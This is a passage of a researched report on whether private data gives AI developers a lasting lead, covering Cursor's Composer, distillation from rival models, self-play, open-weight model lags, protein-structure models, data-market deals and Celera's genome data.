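*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Composer 2.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on the Coding Agent Index, run by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, when those models used lower reasoning settings or ran inside Cursor's own command-line tool. At their highest settings, in their own developers' tools, those models scored 67 and 65. Composer's clearest advantage was its price of $0.44 per task in fast mode, compared with $4.14 for Claude Opus 4.7 at its maximum setting.

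Training on users probably accounts for some of this, but so does the open-source model that Cursor started with and trained further for its own product. Other developers' work therefore supplied much of Composer's basic ability. Fitting a model to one tool can also raise its score without training on users.

Users' choices do not clearly favour Cursor's model either. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reviewed figures that Cursor published and found that programmers accept code more often from expensive models than from cheap ones, which include Cursor's Composer. Cursor has seen how its users judge several companies' models, but that has not been enough to make up for a larger model's other strengths.

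SpaceX had the same problem. In July 2026 it released Grok 4.5, the first model it trained with Cursor (Moon (2026), in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*). On the day the purchase closed in August, Elon Musk told Cursor's staff that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind its competitors, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. A few months is a short trial. Later gains will be hard to attribute to users, because Cursor (2026) also gained access to what it calls the largest fleet of GPUs (AI chips) in the world.

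The effect of user data is also hard to separate from that of computing power at OpenAI. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reports that OpenAI built its main models on the same base model, GPT-4o, for 18 months, and credits their improvement to further training and more computing power for reinforcement learning. ChatGPT had a huge number of users throughout, so records of their use may have helped, but a rival with the same chips and enough purchased training tasks might have improved as much. Causation also runs the other way, because programmers choose agents that are already good.

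Cursor's supply of user data depends partly on its rivals' models. Ehsan (2026), in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*, observes that programmers chose Cursor partly because it seemed neutral between AI models, and that SpaceX has now put its own brand on it. If a rival withdrew its models, Cursor would lose some of the programmers who came for them, along with the records of their work.

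## How do rivals and open models get round data they do not have?

Cursor built Composer on another developer's open model, and so benefited from data and computing power it had never paid for. Other rivals without private data train on a leading model's answers, generate their own examples, or look for an algorithm that learns more from public data.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay about developers with little computing power, argues that a method closes a gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. When both adopt the same better algorithm, the leader usually stays ahead. Training on the answers of a leader's model helps the follower more, because the leader has no better model to learn from.

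### What a model's answers give away

A language model gives every possible next word a probability and then picks one. In the original form of distillation, one developer owns both models, so it can see these probabilities and train the smaller model (the student) to reproduce those of the larger one (the teacher). It does this by minimising

loss = −Σ p_T(x) log p_S(x)

where p_T(x) and p_S(x) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to word x, and the sum runs over all possible words. The loss is lowest when the two agree exactly.

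A rival usually sees only the words the teacher picked, but it can still train its student to give those words a high probability. The teacher picks words in proportion to p_T, so with enough text the average loss is about the same as it would be if the rival could see the teacher's probabilities.

A model trained on another model's answers picks up part of what that model learned from private data. Suppose a coding company has learned from millions of rejected edits that programmers dislike an agent rewriting a whole file to fix one line, so its model makes short fixes. A rival that trains on that model's answers will get a model that makes short fixes too, without having seen any of the rejections. But the rival won't know why short fixes are better, or when a rewrite would have saved time.

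Distillation needs little text. Epoch AI estimates that distilling DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, takes around 4 billion tokens, and thinks the Chinese developer MiniMax may have got 100 billion tokens from its interactions with Anthropic's Claude. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, those amounts would cost $100,000 and $2.5 million.

It is harder to say how much a follower gains from distillation. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included some distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but other improvements contributed. From this and similarly limited evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the computing power a developer needs severalfold, which would narrow a tenfold gap in computing power but not close it.

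Distilled models also keep some abilities better than others. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.3 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 71.5 percent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four answer choices each. A distilled model about a twenty-fifth of its size scored 83.9 percent on MATH but only 33.8 percent on GPQA, where random guessing would score about 25 percent. The small model seems to have learned how to work through problems, but it has little room for the facts that science questions require. A larger distilled model, nearly the size of R1, scored three points lower than R1 on MATH and nine points lower on GPQA.

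### Accusations and countermeasures in 2026

By April 2026 Anthropic had accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of distilling from Claude. In July a White House official said that Moonshot had distilled American models and used banned Nvidia chips to build its open-weight model Kimi K3. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan, 2026, *White House*).

Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and the official was defending American export controls, so neither was neutral. *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, an article in Nathan Lambert's open-model newsletter Interconnects, argues that distillation contributed at most a small part of Kimi K3's ability. It credits Moonshot's own work on data, algorithms and practice environments. K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, behind Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol Max.

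A developer can make distillation harder by hiding its model's written reasoning, limiting how much one account can ask, and closing accounts whose questions look like an attempt to build a training set. These safeguards seem to have had some effect. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese developer Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5. One unnamed person familiar with the matter said this was partly because of better safeguards against distillation. If that is right, Z.ai had been getting something from American models that it could not quickly produce itself.

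Developers can also withhold their best models or offer them only to selected customers, leaving rivals with only older models to distil.

### Why measurements are harder to copy

Distillation works well for code and prose because the model's output is itself what users want. A thousand-word solution to a programming problem contains the steps as well as the result. By contrast, a model that predicts binding strength returns a single number, which is useful only if it is right.

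A rival with access to such a model could still query it on a million molecules and train a new model on the predictions. The new model would learn the original's errors along with its knowledge. The federated OpenFold3 model, the best-documented model trained on private protein structures, predicted the correct pose for only 46.8 percent of ligands in its own held-out test. Wrong predictions are also hard to filter out because the confidence scores of such models are a poor guide to accuracy.

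Most owners of physical data also have less reason to let outsiders see their models' answers. OpenAI has to let people use its models to earn money from them, but a drug company sells medicines, so it can keep its model private and publish only the molecules it patents. Rivals then learn about a few successes but not the thousands of failures. The five companies behind the federated model share it only among themselves, and Isomorphic Labs keeps its IsoDDE system private.

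Companies that sell access to a model trained on physical data are more exposed to copying. Physical Intelligence runs its newest robot models as an online service, so its customers could record the movements the model chooses. Those recordings would show good movements, though, and a robot also learns from bad ones.

### When a model can make its own examples

AlphaGo Zero is the classic case of a system that replaced human data with its own. David Silver's team at DeepMind described it in *Nature* in 2017. An earlier AlphaGo had trained on about 30 million positions from games between people before beating the champion Lee Sedol at Go in 2016. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then won 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated Lee.

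AlphaGo Zero's neural network looks at a board and produces a probability p(a) for each possible move a, along with an estimate v of who will win. Before each move, a search program uses the network to explore what might follow, which gives better move probabilities, π(a). At the end of the game the rules settle the result z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Leaving out a small penalty on large parameters, training minimises

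loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

The first term trains the network to predict who wins. The second has the same form as the distillation loss, with the network's own search as the teacher. Each round of training improves the network, which improves the search, which gives the network a better teacher.

DeepMind also trained the same kind of network on human games. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught player overtook it in playing strength within a day. After that, a private record of every professional game would have given its owner very little advantage. DeepMind's own lead didn't last either. In May 2018 Facebook released ELF OpenGo, an open reproduction trained on about 2,000 chips. ELF OpenGo won all 14 of its games against four leading professionals.

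Self-play worked in Go because the rules are known exactly and a computer can apply them to any game with almost no computation. Proof checkers provide the same advantage in mathematics, and automatic tests provide much of it in programming. Simulated traffic for cars and video of human hands for robots are rougher substitutes because they leave out some of the physics or behaviour that matters.

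A rough simulator can substitute for a limited number of real measurements. Suppose a laboratory wants to know one property of a material, and each real measurement has a random error with a variance of 1. The average of m measurements then has an expected squared error of 1/m. Running a simulator many times averages out its random error but leaves its systematic error δ, so its squared error approaches δ². The simulator is then about as accurate as the average of 1/δ² real measurements.

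| Simulator's systematic error (δ) | Squared error after unlimited runs | Real measurements that do as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 10,000 |

Unlimited runs of a simulator with a systematic error, δ, of 0.5 are as informative as four experiments. For Go, δ is zero, so no collection of human games could match unlimited simulated play. Private measurements keep their value where δ is large, as it probably is for new superconductors or for a drug's effect on patients. They lose that value when somebody builds a better simulator. The measurements may themselves help to build it, because a developer needs real measurements to find and correct the systematic error.

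Where no rule or simulator exists, a model can also train on its own predictions. This sometimes helps it apply what it has already learned more consistently, but it can't reveal that something it learned is false. Biohub, a non-profit founded by Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, has used its models to predict 1.1 billion protein structures. Nobody has measured more than a tiny fraction of those structures, so a rival that trained on them would mainly be distilling Biohub's models.

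### Biology after AlphaFold 3

Protein modelling is the best-documented example of how far better algorithms can go on public data. Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 in May 2024 and restricted its use. Academic groups had come close to its predecessor, AlphaFold 2, within seven months of its release, and they did about as well with AlphaFold 3. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1 in November 2024 and reported that it was about as accurate as AlphaFold 3. In June 2025 they released Boltz-2 with Recursion, adding predictions of how tightly a drug binds. Companies can use both Boltz models commercially.

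In March 2026 the OpenFold Consortium, a non-profit group of academic and industry partners, published OpenFold3's training data as well as its parameters and code, so anyone with enough chips can repeat the training or change it. In the consortium's own tests, the model was competitive with AlphaFold 3 on most kinds of molecule, but predicting how antibodies attach to their targets remained a weakness.

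Biohub's ESMFold2, which followed in June, draws on a different public resource, protein sequences. Its language model was trained on about 2.8 billion of them, according to Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution*. Sequences are far easier to obtain than structures, and they contain clues to structure. If two parts of a protein touch, a mutation in one often survives only when the other changes to fit, so parts that change together across thousands of species are probably close together. Biohub also used ESMFold2 to design small proteins that attach to five disease targets. In laboratory tests, 36 to 88 percent of these designs worked, as did 15 to 29 percent of its antibody-like designs.

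*Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (Jang, Kim and Ahn, September 2026), from the South Korean university KAIST, provides a more independent comparison of AlphaFold 3 with ESMFold2 and Protenix, an open model from ByteDance. It also shows how to pass information between models without retraining them, by learning a simple translation between their internal descriptions of the same molecules. The table shows the percentage of predictions that succeeded. The last row uses molecules unlike those in the training data.

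| Task | AlphaFold 3 | Protenix | ESMFold2 | ESMFold2 combined with other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein and small molecule | 61 | 63 | 64 | 68 |
| Antibody and target | 52 | 48 | 52 | 63 |
| Protein and protein | 74 | 74 | 76 | 78 |
| Unfamiliar small molecules | 29 | 21 | 28 | 29 |

The open models have caught up with AlphaFold 3 on the first three tasks, within a few points that could be due to chance. ESMFold2 was still behind on some harder problems, such as large assemblies of several proteins. The combined model used AlphaFold 3 as a source, so it was not fully independent of Google DeepMind's work.

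Combining the models produced 17 percent fewer failures than AlphaFold 3 on ordinary small molecules, but no fewer on unfamiliar ones. The federated OpenFold3 model failed on 19 percent fewer interfaces than Boltz-2 after training on about three times as many drug-relevant structures. The tests differ, so these figures can't be compared precisely. They suggest that a clever algorithm can help as much as a large private archive where public data already covers similar molecules, but much less where it doesn't. Protein sequences can't make up for the missing data either, because proteins haven't evolved in response to most synthetic drugs.

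AlphaFold 3 also trained mainly on public structures, so the open models that caught up with it had to match its better methods but had little private data to make up for. The federated model's lead over Boltz-2 in September 2026 came from private data. Better published algorithms may not close that gap, because the five companies can use them too and train the improved model on their own structures.

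### How far behind are open models?

Evaluators of general-purpose AI usually measure the gap between open-weight and closed models by how long ago a closed model first reached the open-weight model's score. Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* on 3 December 2026, using an index from Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

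Government testers find longer lags. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests Chinese models against American ones. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) put that model, released in June, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model on hacking tasks. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, lists results on general ability and on reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers hacking.

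| When | Evaluator | Open-weight model | What the test covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best available since January | General ability | 4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | About 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long hacking tasks | About 7 months |
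| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Best available | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 3 months |

The lag is longer on agent tasks with many steps, but open models are still good enough for a lot of paid work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) says that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's revenue growth, whereas nobody used the celebrated DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work.

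Public benchmarks may overstate the abilities of open models. On GPQA, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 91 percent, the same as Claude Opus 4.8 and four points below GPT-5.5. CAISI also has a private test in which a model must rewrite a program in another programming language and pass hidden checks. GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent on it, Opus 4.8 scored 61 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Z.ai had placed its model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but on this test it was well behind even the older Opus 4.6. Developers can't tune a model to questions they have never seen, and a distilled model may be especially likely to do well on familiar tests and worse elsewhere.

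All these figures are backward-looking. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes them from the time the follower will need to reach today's best model. The two are equal only if both sides keep progressing at the same speed. A durable advantage depends on the time the follower will need, which nobody can observe yet. Closed developers may also have reached a given score privately, months before they released anything.

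### Is the lag made of chips or data?

Much of the evidence points to chips. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in foreign data centers. People familiar with Moonshot told The Business Times that the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to at least a year if it loses that computing power entirely. Its data and staff would stay the same, so the longer wait is close to a direct estimate of what the chips contribute.

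Between releases, an open model falls one day further behind every day. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its parameters came out on 4 November and 93 days behind 29 days later. If every Moonshot model were 64 days behind at release, the average lag would be about 155 days with a release every six months and about 247 days with one every year. Releases from other open developers would partly fill the gaps between Moonshot's, unless the rule slowed them too.

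However, access to computing power does not by itself give a developer the lead among open models. Amazon is one of the largest owners of AI chips and faces no export controls, yet its Ergo trails Kimi by about three months, perhaps because Amazon gave the project only a small share of its chips.

If the unnamed source is right, the delay to GLM-5.5 is the clearest sign that data matters as well as chips, because Z.ai lost access to another model's outputs before the chip rule took effect. The Business Times reports that the rule could push the release into 2027. The two obstacles arrived within weeks of each other, so it will be hard to tell how much each contributed to the delay. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the same two obstacles across the whole Chinese industry.

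A shortage of data could also explain the longer lags on agent tasks. Epoch AI argues that a model cannot learn to reason across many environments from a stronger model's answers alone, and needs large amounts of trial and error of its own. That requires practice tasks, and the leading Chinese developers' heavy spending with American data suppliers suggests that they are short of data. But trial and error also uses a great deal of computing power, so the longer lag could come from a shortage of either data or chips.

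A cleaner test would be to train one model twice on the same chips, once with purchased tasks and a stronger model's answers and once without. Until a developer publishes such a test, the best reading is that chips explain most of the general lag. Data explains an uncertain part of the rest, and that data is mostly other models' answers and practice tasks that anyone with money can order. Open developers mostly lack records of users' behaviour, yet they have stayed within a few months of the leaders.

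### What if the decisive data were physical?

Open models stay close to the leading models in chat and coding because their developers can train on those models' answers, buy practice tasks, and check results by computer. These methods are less available for physical measurements. An open developer would have to run the experiments or find someone willing to share the data, and its lag would depend on how long that took. If AI in materials science or drug discovery came to depend on such data, the lag could grow from months to years in those fields while staying short in general ability.

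Open models would still matter as a starting point, as OpenFold3 did for the federated project. But the drug companies kept the improved model, so open developers get little back. Each improvement to OpenFold3 helps those companies at least as much as it helps a developer with no archive.

An open model could match private models only where it is accurate enough for buyers' needs. Boltz-2 may be enough for a chemist who wants a rough idea of where a molecule will bind, but a chemist choosing which of 50 expensive compounds to make may pay for a private model that is right more often.

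The remaining route is for owners to release models trained on their private data, as Physical Intelligence did with its earlier robot models. These releases attract developers, and the owner gives up little once it has a better model. The owner also decides how far the open model lags behind its best one, and it can change its policy quickly. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg published an essay in July 2024 calling open-source AI the path forward, but by April 2026 the company was reportedly planning to keep the parameters of its next generation of models private, at least at first.

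## Does private data concentrate the market, and who collects the profit?

Private data can concentrate a market in a few firms, and it can earn someone a large profit, but it need not do both. Suppose twenty drug companies each own an archive that improves a model by about the same amount. No single company controls the data, but one developer whose model all twenty need could still take most of the gain. If one hospital network holds the only records of a rare disease, the network may collect the profit by charging every developer that wants them.

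Market concentration and the split of profits depend largely on whether the data is an archive or a stream. The owner of an archive can deal with several developers at once. Bristol Myers Squibb, for example, trained OpenFold3 with four other drug companies, hired insitro to look for ALS targets, and now works with Anthropic on drug development. Waymo and Cursor run the products that generate their streams, so they have no outside owner to pay, although Cursor's customers can withhold their records. A developer without its own stream has to buy a company that holds data, license the data, or offer something in exchange for it.

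### Buying a data supplier

In June 2025 Meta bought 49 percent of Scale AI, whose main business was preparing and labelling training data for AI developers. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) reported that Meta paid around $15 billion in cash for shares without voting rights, in a deal that valued Scale at more than $29 billion. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to work on "superintelligence".

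Several of Scale's customers compete with Meta, and Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (2025) described concern that the deal would let Meta see what they were developing. Meta's shares gave it no formal control, but a developer's orders for training data show what it is trying to improve, and customers began to pull back before they knew how much Meta could see. Google, Scale's largest customer, had planned to spend $200 million with Scale that year, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s Scale AI investment pushes Google to walk away*, but it reportedly approached Scale's competitors. Fortune (2025) also reported that Microsoft and xAI were looking to pull back. OpenAI's finance chief signalled that OpenAI would keep working with Scale, but within days OpenAI was phasing the work out.

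Meta's rivals moved their orders from Scale to other data companies (Perrigo, 2025, *How Meta’s Scale Deal Upended the AI Data Industry*). Scale cut about 14 percent of its staff a month later. By July 2026 it expected its business applications to overtake its data business within 18 months (Dina, 2026, *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*). In December it laid off dozens more people from the team that serves AI labs. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) still lists OpenAI and Google among that team's clients, so some of Meta's rivals may have kept using Scale.

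Meta still had to label data itself after buying the stake. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) reports that a year after the deal, Meta was drafting its own engineers to do the work, and that even its chief technology officer called the reorganisation "atrocious".

Scale sold a service that its competitors could also provide, so the purchase spread the business among more firms. Buying an archive that nobody can rebuild would be more likely to shut rivals out, and competition authorities have acted on that concern. When Google bought Fitbit, which makes fitness trackers, the European Commission approved the deal in December 2020 only on condition that Google kept Fitbit's data out of its advertising business. Manne, Auer and colleagues (2024) discuss this case and others like it in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, a submission to the US Justice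 Department, and find little evidence for the authorities' concern.

### Why exclusive licences are rare

An exclusive licence could shut rivals out without any purchase. But Radsch (2026, *Layered Data, Layered Power*) reviewed public information about deals between data owners and AI developers and found that exclusivity is extraordinarily rare.

Price is probably one reason developers rarely buy exclusive access to a dataset. As with practice tasks for AI agents, an exclusive buyer has to pay roughly what the owner could earn by selling to every buyer, and a single dataset rarely gives a large enough lead to justify that.

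A licence can still exclude some rivals. According to Radsch, the discussion site Reddit made $60 million deals with Google and OpenAI, then blocked other companies' crawlers, leaving Google as the only search engine with access to the site. Some owners can license their data only as part of a deal that includes a particular company's cloud computing. Others are paid partly in AI credits and tools, which makes it harder for them to switch to another developer.

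Drug companies' deals with AI developers are harder to assess because the contracts are private. Isomorphic Labs raised $5 billion in November 2026 and signed a research deal with Merck two days later, according to *AI Labs Are No Longer Just Selling Tools To Drug Developers* in Capsul News, the newsletter that published Ellis-Taitt (2026). The important term for Merck's competitors is whether Isomorphic may use Merck's data to train a model that also serves Johnson & Johnson, Eli Lilly and Novartis. Isomorphic has built separate versions of IsoDDE for its work with partners, which suggests that it keeps some of their data apart, but outsiders cannot check.

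### Does data entrench large firms?

Radsch, of the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopolies, argues that regulators miss the power of large technology firms because they look at one product at a time. These firms combine their own users' records with licensed data, web material and data that their models generate. Google, for example, can use what it learns from search to improve an AI assistant, and the assistant's users then produce more records.

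Large firms can also set the terms on which others supply data. Radsch writes that publishers cannot keep their pages out of Google's AI summaries without risking their place in its search results. By the end of 2025, more than 60 percent of Google searches showed such a summary. Radsch also does not expect generated data to help newcomers much, because its quality depends on the real data used to train the model that generates it.

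Alden Abbott, a former general counsel of the US Federal Trade Commission, disputes this in *AI, Antitrust, and the Mirage of Data Dominance* (2026). He points out that US antitrust law forbids conduct that shuts rivals out, but owning a useful asset is lawful. Data can also be valuable without being essential. A legal AI product may depend more on statutes, court decisions and a law firm's own documents than on a vast general dataset. Rivals can license data, generate it, distil a stronger model or start from an open-weight one. Abbott would still have the authorities challenge exclusive contracts that cut rivals off from essential data, and mergers that remove a future competitor.

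Manne and colleagues also rely on the diminishing returns to data. They object that if using data to improve a product counts as a barrier to entry, then so does any other improvement, and the law would punish firms for competing.

The companies with the most user data did not lead from the start, which suggests that user data is not decisive. Google and Meta had far more data than OpenAI, but in April 2023 ChatGPT had 206.7 million unique visitors and Google's Bard had 19.5 million. Three years later Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot held the top three places on Artificial Analysis' index, and none of them runs a large search engine or social network.

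These facts count against the claim that user data decides who builds the best model. They count less against Radsch's point about terms and defaults, because Google can put its AI in front of people who never chose it. Allcott and colleagues' web search experiment fits this reading, since inertia and mistaken beliefs protected Google much more than its data did.

Abbott's market evidence is also narrower than his conclusion. He cites Stanford figures showing that the gap between the best closed and open-weight models on some benchmarks shrank from 8.04 percent in January 2024 to 1.70 percent in February 2025. In most later tests, open models were three to eight months behind, so the gap has stayed small but has not closed. But those tests mostly cover text, code and general reasoning, so they are weak evidence about fields where the scarce input is protein structures or driverless-car mileage.

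Funding is a better guide to those fields, and companies have entered them quickly. Periodic, Generalist and Genesis have each raised hundreds of millions of dollars. Fewer serious competitors have entered the driverless car market. A newcomer there would need cars, local operations and a safety record as well as data, so the small number of rivals doesn't prove that data keeps others out.

Abbott makes the stronger argument about whether data has already closed the market for general AI models, but Radsch is right that US law is slow to act. A court found that Google had illegally kept its monopoly in search, but the remedies left Google free to use its search data to improve its AI.

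### What an archive's owner can charge

Suppose an archive would add $100 million to the value of one developer's model and has no other value to its owner. If the developer and the owner are equally good at bargaining, they might split the gain at a price of $50 million. If a second developer would gain $80 million from the same archive, the owner can refuse anything less than $80 million. If instead a second owner has an equally useful archive, the developer can buy from whichever owner charges less, and the price falls towards the cost of preparing the data.

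A data owner is in an even stronger position if it doesn't need a developer. The five drug companies behind the federated OpenFold3 model trained it themselves, so any gain reaches each company through its own drug projects. They would compete away the whole benefit only if they pursued the same targets.

Eli Lilly's TuneLab gives start-ups free models in exchange for their experimental results. It uses federated training, so the start-ups keep their records. A start-up gives up some exclusivity over its data, but it could not have trained a good model on that data alone, and it avoids the cost of building one.

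Lilly probably does not gain much from the volume of these contributions. If 100 start-ups each supplied 500 results, the 50,000 results would add only about 0.02 percent to an archive the size of the average MELLODDY member's. The results are more useful if they cover chemistry that Lilly's own scientists have not tried.

TuneLab also limits what an AI developer can charge these start-ups, because a company that gets useful predictions from Lilly for free has less reason to pay for them elsewhere. Lilly has to offer something better than the free open models, or the start-ups will keep their data to themselves.

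### When data owners compete with each other

Many data owners fine-tune another company's model and sell a product based on it. Harvey and Thomson Reuters, for example, fine-tuned OpenAI's models to make rival assistants for lawyers. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) analyses a market like this, with one model provider and two competing firms.

The provider first sets a price p_I for each use of its model and a price p_F for each unit of data used in fine-tuning. Each firm then chooses V, the amount of its private data to use. The quality of its product is q = α + V, where α is the quality of the provider's basic model. Finally, the firms set their own prices, and the demand for firm 1's product is

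d₁ = 1 − p₁ − θ_p(p₁ − p₂) + q₁ + θ_q(q₁ − q₂)

where θ_p measures how readily customers move to the cheaper product and θ_q how readily they move to the better one. Preparing the data costs each firm c_V × V², so every extra unit costs more than the last. This cost can be substantial. Thomson Reuters' lawyers and engineers reportedly spent 4,000 hours refining 30,000 legal questions, or eight minutes on each.

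The table applies these formulas to an invented case in which α and p_I are 0.5, p_F is 0.1 and c_V is 2. Both kinds of competition start at a strength of 1, and then one doubles while the provider's prices stay the same.

| Competition between the firms | Data each firm uses | Product price | Each firm's profit | Provider's revenue per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ_p = 1, θ_q = 1 | 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
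| Stronger on price (θ_p = 2) | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Stronger on quality (θ_q = 2) | 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.44 |

Stronger price competition shrinks the profit on each sale, so a better product is worth less to each firm, and each uses about a third less of its data. Stronger quality competition makes each firm use 64 percent more. Both products improve equally, so neither firm wins customers from the other, but both pay for the extra data.

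In the full model, the provider also adjusts its prices. When price competition intensifies, the provider charges less for fine-tuning, and the firms' profits can rise. When quality competition intensifies, the provider charges more. Qian and colleagues prove that its profit then always rises and the firms' profits always fall, even though the firms' private data makes the products better.

That result depends on the provider having no rival. A firm that could take its data to another developer, or fine-tune an open-weight model on rented chips, would not accept such high prices. In the theoretical model, every unit of data raises quality by the same amount, whereas on real learning curves each extra unit helps less. The model also assumes that the two firms are identical, so neither has a better archive, and that the provider never uses their data to improve its basic model or sells a competing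 product.

### When the model supplier enters its customers' business

In drug discovery, model suppliers have started to do their customers' work. Anthropic launched a version of Claude for life sciences in October 2025 and bought the start-up Coefficient Bio the following April, reportedly for about $400 million. Muppidi and Palazzolo's *Anthropic Acquires Startup Coefficient Bio for About $400 Million* cites one unnamed source for the price, and the journalist Eric Newcomer obtained a company letter describing the deal. Neither company had responded to Fierce Biotech's requests for confirmation when it published *Anthropic acquires stealth AI startup Coefficient Bio in $400M deal*.

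Anthropic seems to have bought Coefficient for people who knew how to use drug data, and probably not for an archive of it. Coefficient was less than a year old, with fewer than ten employees and no disclosed product or revenue, according to Chowdhry's *Anthropic Acquired Coefficient Bio In A $400 Million Deal (Report)*. Its founding team included researchers from Genentech's computational drug discovery unit. The reported price of $400 million comes to more than $40 million per employee.

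Anthropic then began to produce its own data. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Anthropic Enters the Health-Care Arena* (2026) reported that the company had an internal drug discovery programme by July 2026, and Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) reported in September that it had set up a biology laboratory. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) lists six partners, including Bristol Myers Squibb and Generate Biomedicines, alongside Anthropic's own programmes for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. OpenAI has bought a platform for coordinating drug programmes, according to Ellis-Taitt.

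Anthropic says the best way to find the bottlenecks in drug development is to "get deeply involved in real drug programs" (quoted in Udinmwen, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%*). The experts in CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease* also see a lucrative business. Both explanations could be true. A laboratory gives Anthropic data it does not have to license, and work with partners shows it where Claude fails, even if it never trains on their records.

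The partners must weigh that help against the risk of strengthening a competitor. The risk is small for now, because few drug companies depend on treatments for rare childhood diseases. If Anthropic moved into common cancers, Bristol Myers Squibb would have more reason to withhold its records and could turn to another model supplier or the federated consortium.

Edward Kliphuis of the investment firm Sofinnova expects a leading AI lab to buy a drug company in 2027, Ellis-Taitt reports. The lab would get decades of measurements that it could not collect quickly. It might also lose other drug companies as customers, as Scale lost much of its work for Meta's rivals.

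## What happens when governments pay for public data instead?

A government can weaken a private lead in data by paying people to collect similar records and publishing them for every developer to use, including the one that was ahead. Public data has overtaken much of the private collections of two genetics companies, Celera and Myriad Genetics, and researchers have measured the effects. Neither company was training AI, but both sold something that depended on records their rivals lacked.

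### How long did Celera's lead last?

The publicly funded Human Genome Project began in 1990 to work out the order of the chemical units in human DNA. Its laboratories had to post new sequences online within 24 hours. In 1998 the scientist Craig Venter launched a private competitor, Celera, which published an incomplete draft in 2001. By 2003 the public project had sequenced every gene in Celera's draft.

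In the meantime, Celera restricted the genes that only it had sequenced. Anyone could look at them, and academics could use them for non-commercial research, but a company that wanted to build a product on them had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for the data, although they knew that the public project would soon publish the same genes. Venter said they "didn't want to wait for it". At those prices, a customer paid $10 million to $30 million for two years of early access.

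Heidi Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, measured how Celera's restrictions affected later research. Of the 27,882 genes in the study, Celera had held 1,682 for a time. Williams compared these with genes that the public project sequenced in the same year. By 2009 scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene and 2.1 on each comparison gene. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests for about 3 percent of the Celera genes and 5.4 percent of the comparison genes.

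This comparison exaggerates the effect, because the public project had given priority to genes that doctors already cared about, such as the one behind Huntington's disease, so Celera's genes were less promising on average. When Williams controlled for how much scientists had written about each gene before anyone sequenced it, the estimated loss fell to between 20 and 30 percent.

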